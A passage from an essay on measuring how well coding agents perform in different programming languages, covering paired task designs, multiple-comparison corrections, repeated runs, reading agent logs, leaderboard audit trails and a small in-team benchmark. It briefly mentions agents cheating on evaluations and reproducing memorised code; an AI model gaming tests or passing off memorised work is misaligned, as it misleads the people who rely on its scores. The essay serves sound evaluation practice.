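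Using the same tasks in both languages lowers the threshold considerably. If the results were independent, the agent would solve about 32 of the 100 tasks in only one language. In practice, tasks that are hard in one language tend to be hard in the other. If the agent solves only 16 tasks in one language but not the other, the threshold falls to 1.96 × √(0.16 / 100), or about eight points.

An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four uncertain scores. With 100 programs of each kind and no pairing, the detection threshold is about 16 points, so the experimenter would probably miss the 14-point interactions in the table. Pairing could lower the threshold to about 11 points. The 400 runs needed would cost about $8,000 at the price of Luu's zstd decoders and $100,000 at the price of the gotree run in *MirrorCode*.

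Comparing many languages also increases the risk of false alarms. HackerNoon used the same formula to compare Python with Java, Rust and Elixir for five models from 2025 on 100 recent contest problems. GPT-5 mini solved 93 problems in Python, 80 in Rust and 63 in Elixir. HackerNoon reported no significant gap between Python and Rust for any model, although GPT-5 mini's 13-point gap exceeds HackerNoon's own threshold of 12.3.

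That gap could still be due to chance, because 15 comparisons at the 5% level would produce nearly one false alarm on average even if the languages were equal. *evalci* (2026), a software library, can apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The correction leaves only three significant gaps in HackerNoon's figures, all between Python and Elixir.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

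Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three openly available models ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in several configurations. The best and worst scores from the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at the setting meant to make output repeatable.

Repeating a task reduces this noise but doesn't show how an agent would do on other tasks. In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each task four times halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds. Running four times as many tasks once each takes the same number of runs and cuts the variance to a quarter.

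Luu's zstd comparison used 40 programs per language, enough to measure well how agents handle zstd in Clojure. Another 400 runs would have confirmed that the agents struggle with bytes, but would not have shown how often that matters in other tasks. Counting repeated runs as separate tasks would make the result look far more precise than it is.

An easy way to check the whole calculation is to run one language twice and treat the two sets of results as if they came from different languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test on two samples from one model. If the method often finds a significant difference between two runs of Python, something is wrong with the method.

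### Reading the agents' logs

A pass rate doesn't show how the agent got its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators must also read the record of what each agent saw and did. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

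In a language comparison, a log can show that an agent found the original online, wrote the program in Python first, or struggled with a broken compiler. In Endoh's experiment, an agent complained that the tests were wrong, which was a clue to the path error. Logs are less useful for detecting memorised code, because an agent can write it without mentioning where it came from.

Reading hundreds of long logs is expensive, and a language model that reads them can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely reveals more than extra runs would, and that people should check a sample of the model's judgements. They also recommend counting a behaviour separately in successful and failed runs, since cheating that nearly always fails can't have inflated the score by much. A comparison between languages should also count the behaviour separately for each language.

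### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Readers can check these precautions only if the experimenter publishes them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, has accepted the article. The trail would report:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
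- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit
- what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its overall findings about SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so others can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate scores. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test but gave no information about the test's tasks.

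Ding shows that some of this is practical by releasing the audit of SWE-Milestone with corrected test lists and the details missing from the benchmark's specifications. Publishing such details could, however, give future models more to memorise. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive material from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. That would work for audit trails too, though most readers would then have to trust the evaluators.

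For a language comparison, the second score should cover the obscure programs. The trail should also list the compiler version, libraries and special instructions for each language, because many of the faults in Luu's setup involved these details.

### A small version for one team

A team can run a simpler test on its own work. Rajendhran describes how Superconductor, which makes a workspace for coding agents, builds benchmarks from a team's merged changes. Agents receive specifications inferred from those changes but never see the original solutions. For its own benchmark, Superconductor chose substantial tasks whose solutions it was proud of. A random selection would be more representative, because choosing tasks this way tends to leave out routine work.

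To compare languages, the team needs standalone pieces of software, such as file importers, report generators and small services. Bug fixes are unsuitable because the existing code already determines the language. The team could pick 20 standalone pieces at random from those it finished after the model's training cutoff. One engineer would write each specification from the original request, and another would check that it covers everything the hidden tests require.

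An agent would then write each piece in the two languages under consideration, with no access to the repository or the internet. Afterwards it would make one change that the team really had to make later. The team should score four things:

- whether the program passes the hidden tests, before and after the change
- whether a reviewer who knows the language would accept the code
- what all the runs cost, including the failures
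- how long people spent reviewing and repairing the result.

With only 20 pieces, the simplest analysis is to count those on which the agent succeeded in one language and failed in the other. If the languages were equally good, each such piece would be a coin toss. Six such pieces would all favour the same language about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. With fewer than six, therefore, the test can't establish a difference in correctness at the 5% level. A difference in cost is easier to establish. If neither language tended to be more expensive, one language or the other would still be more expensive on at least 15 of the 20 pieces only about 4% of the time.

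A clear result would justify using the better language for the team's next project of the same kind, with the same model and harness, but not rewriting a working system or advising other companies. The team should repeat the test before relying on the result with a new model. If the languages perform about equally, the team can reasonably choose the one its engineers review best.
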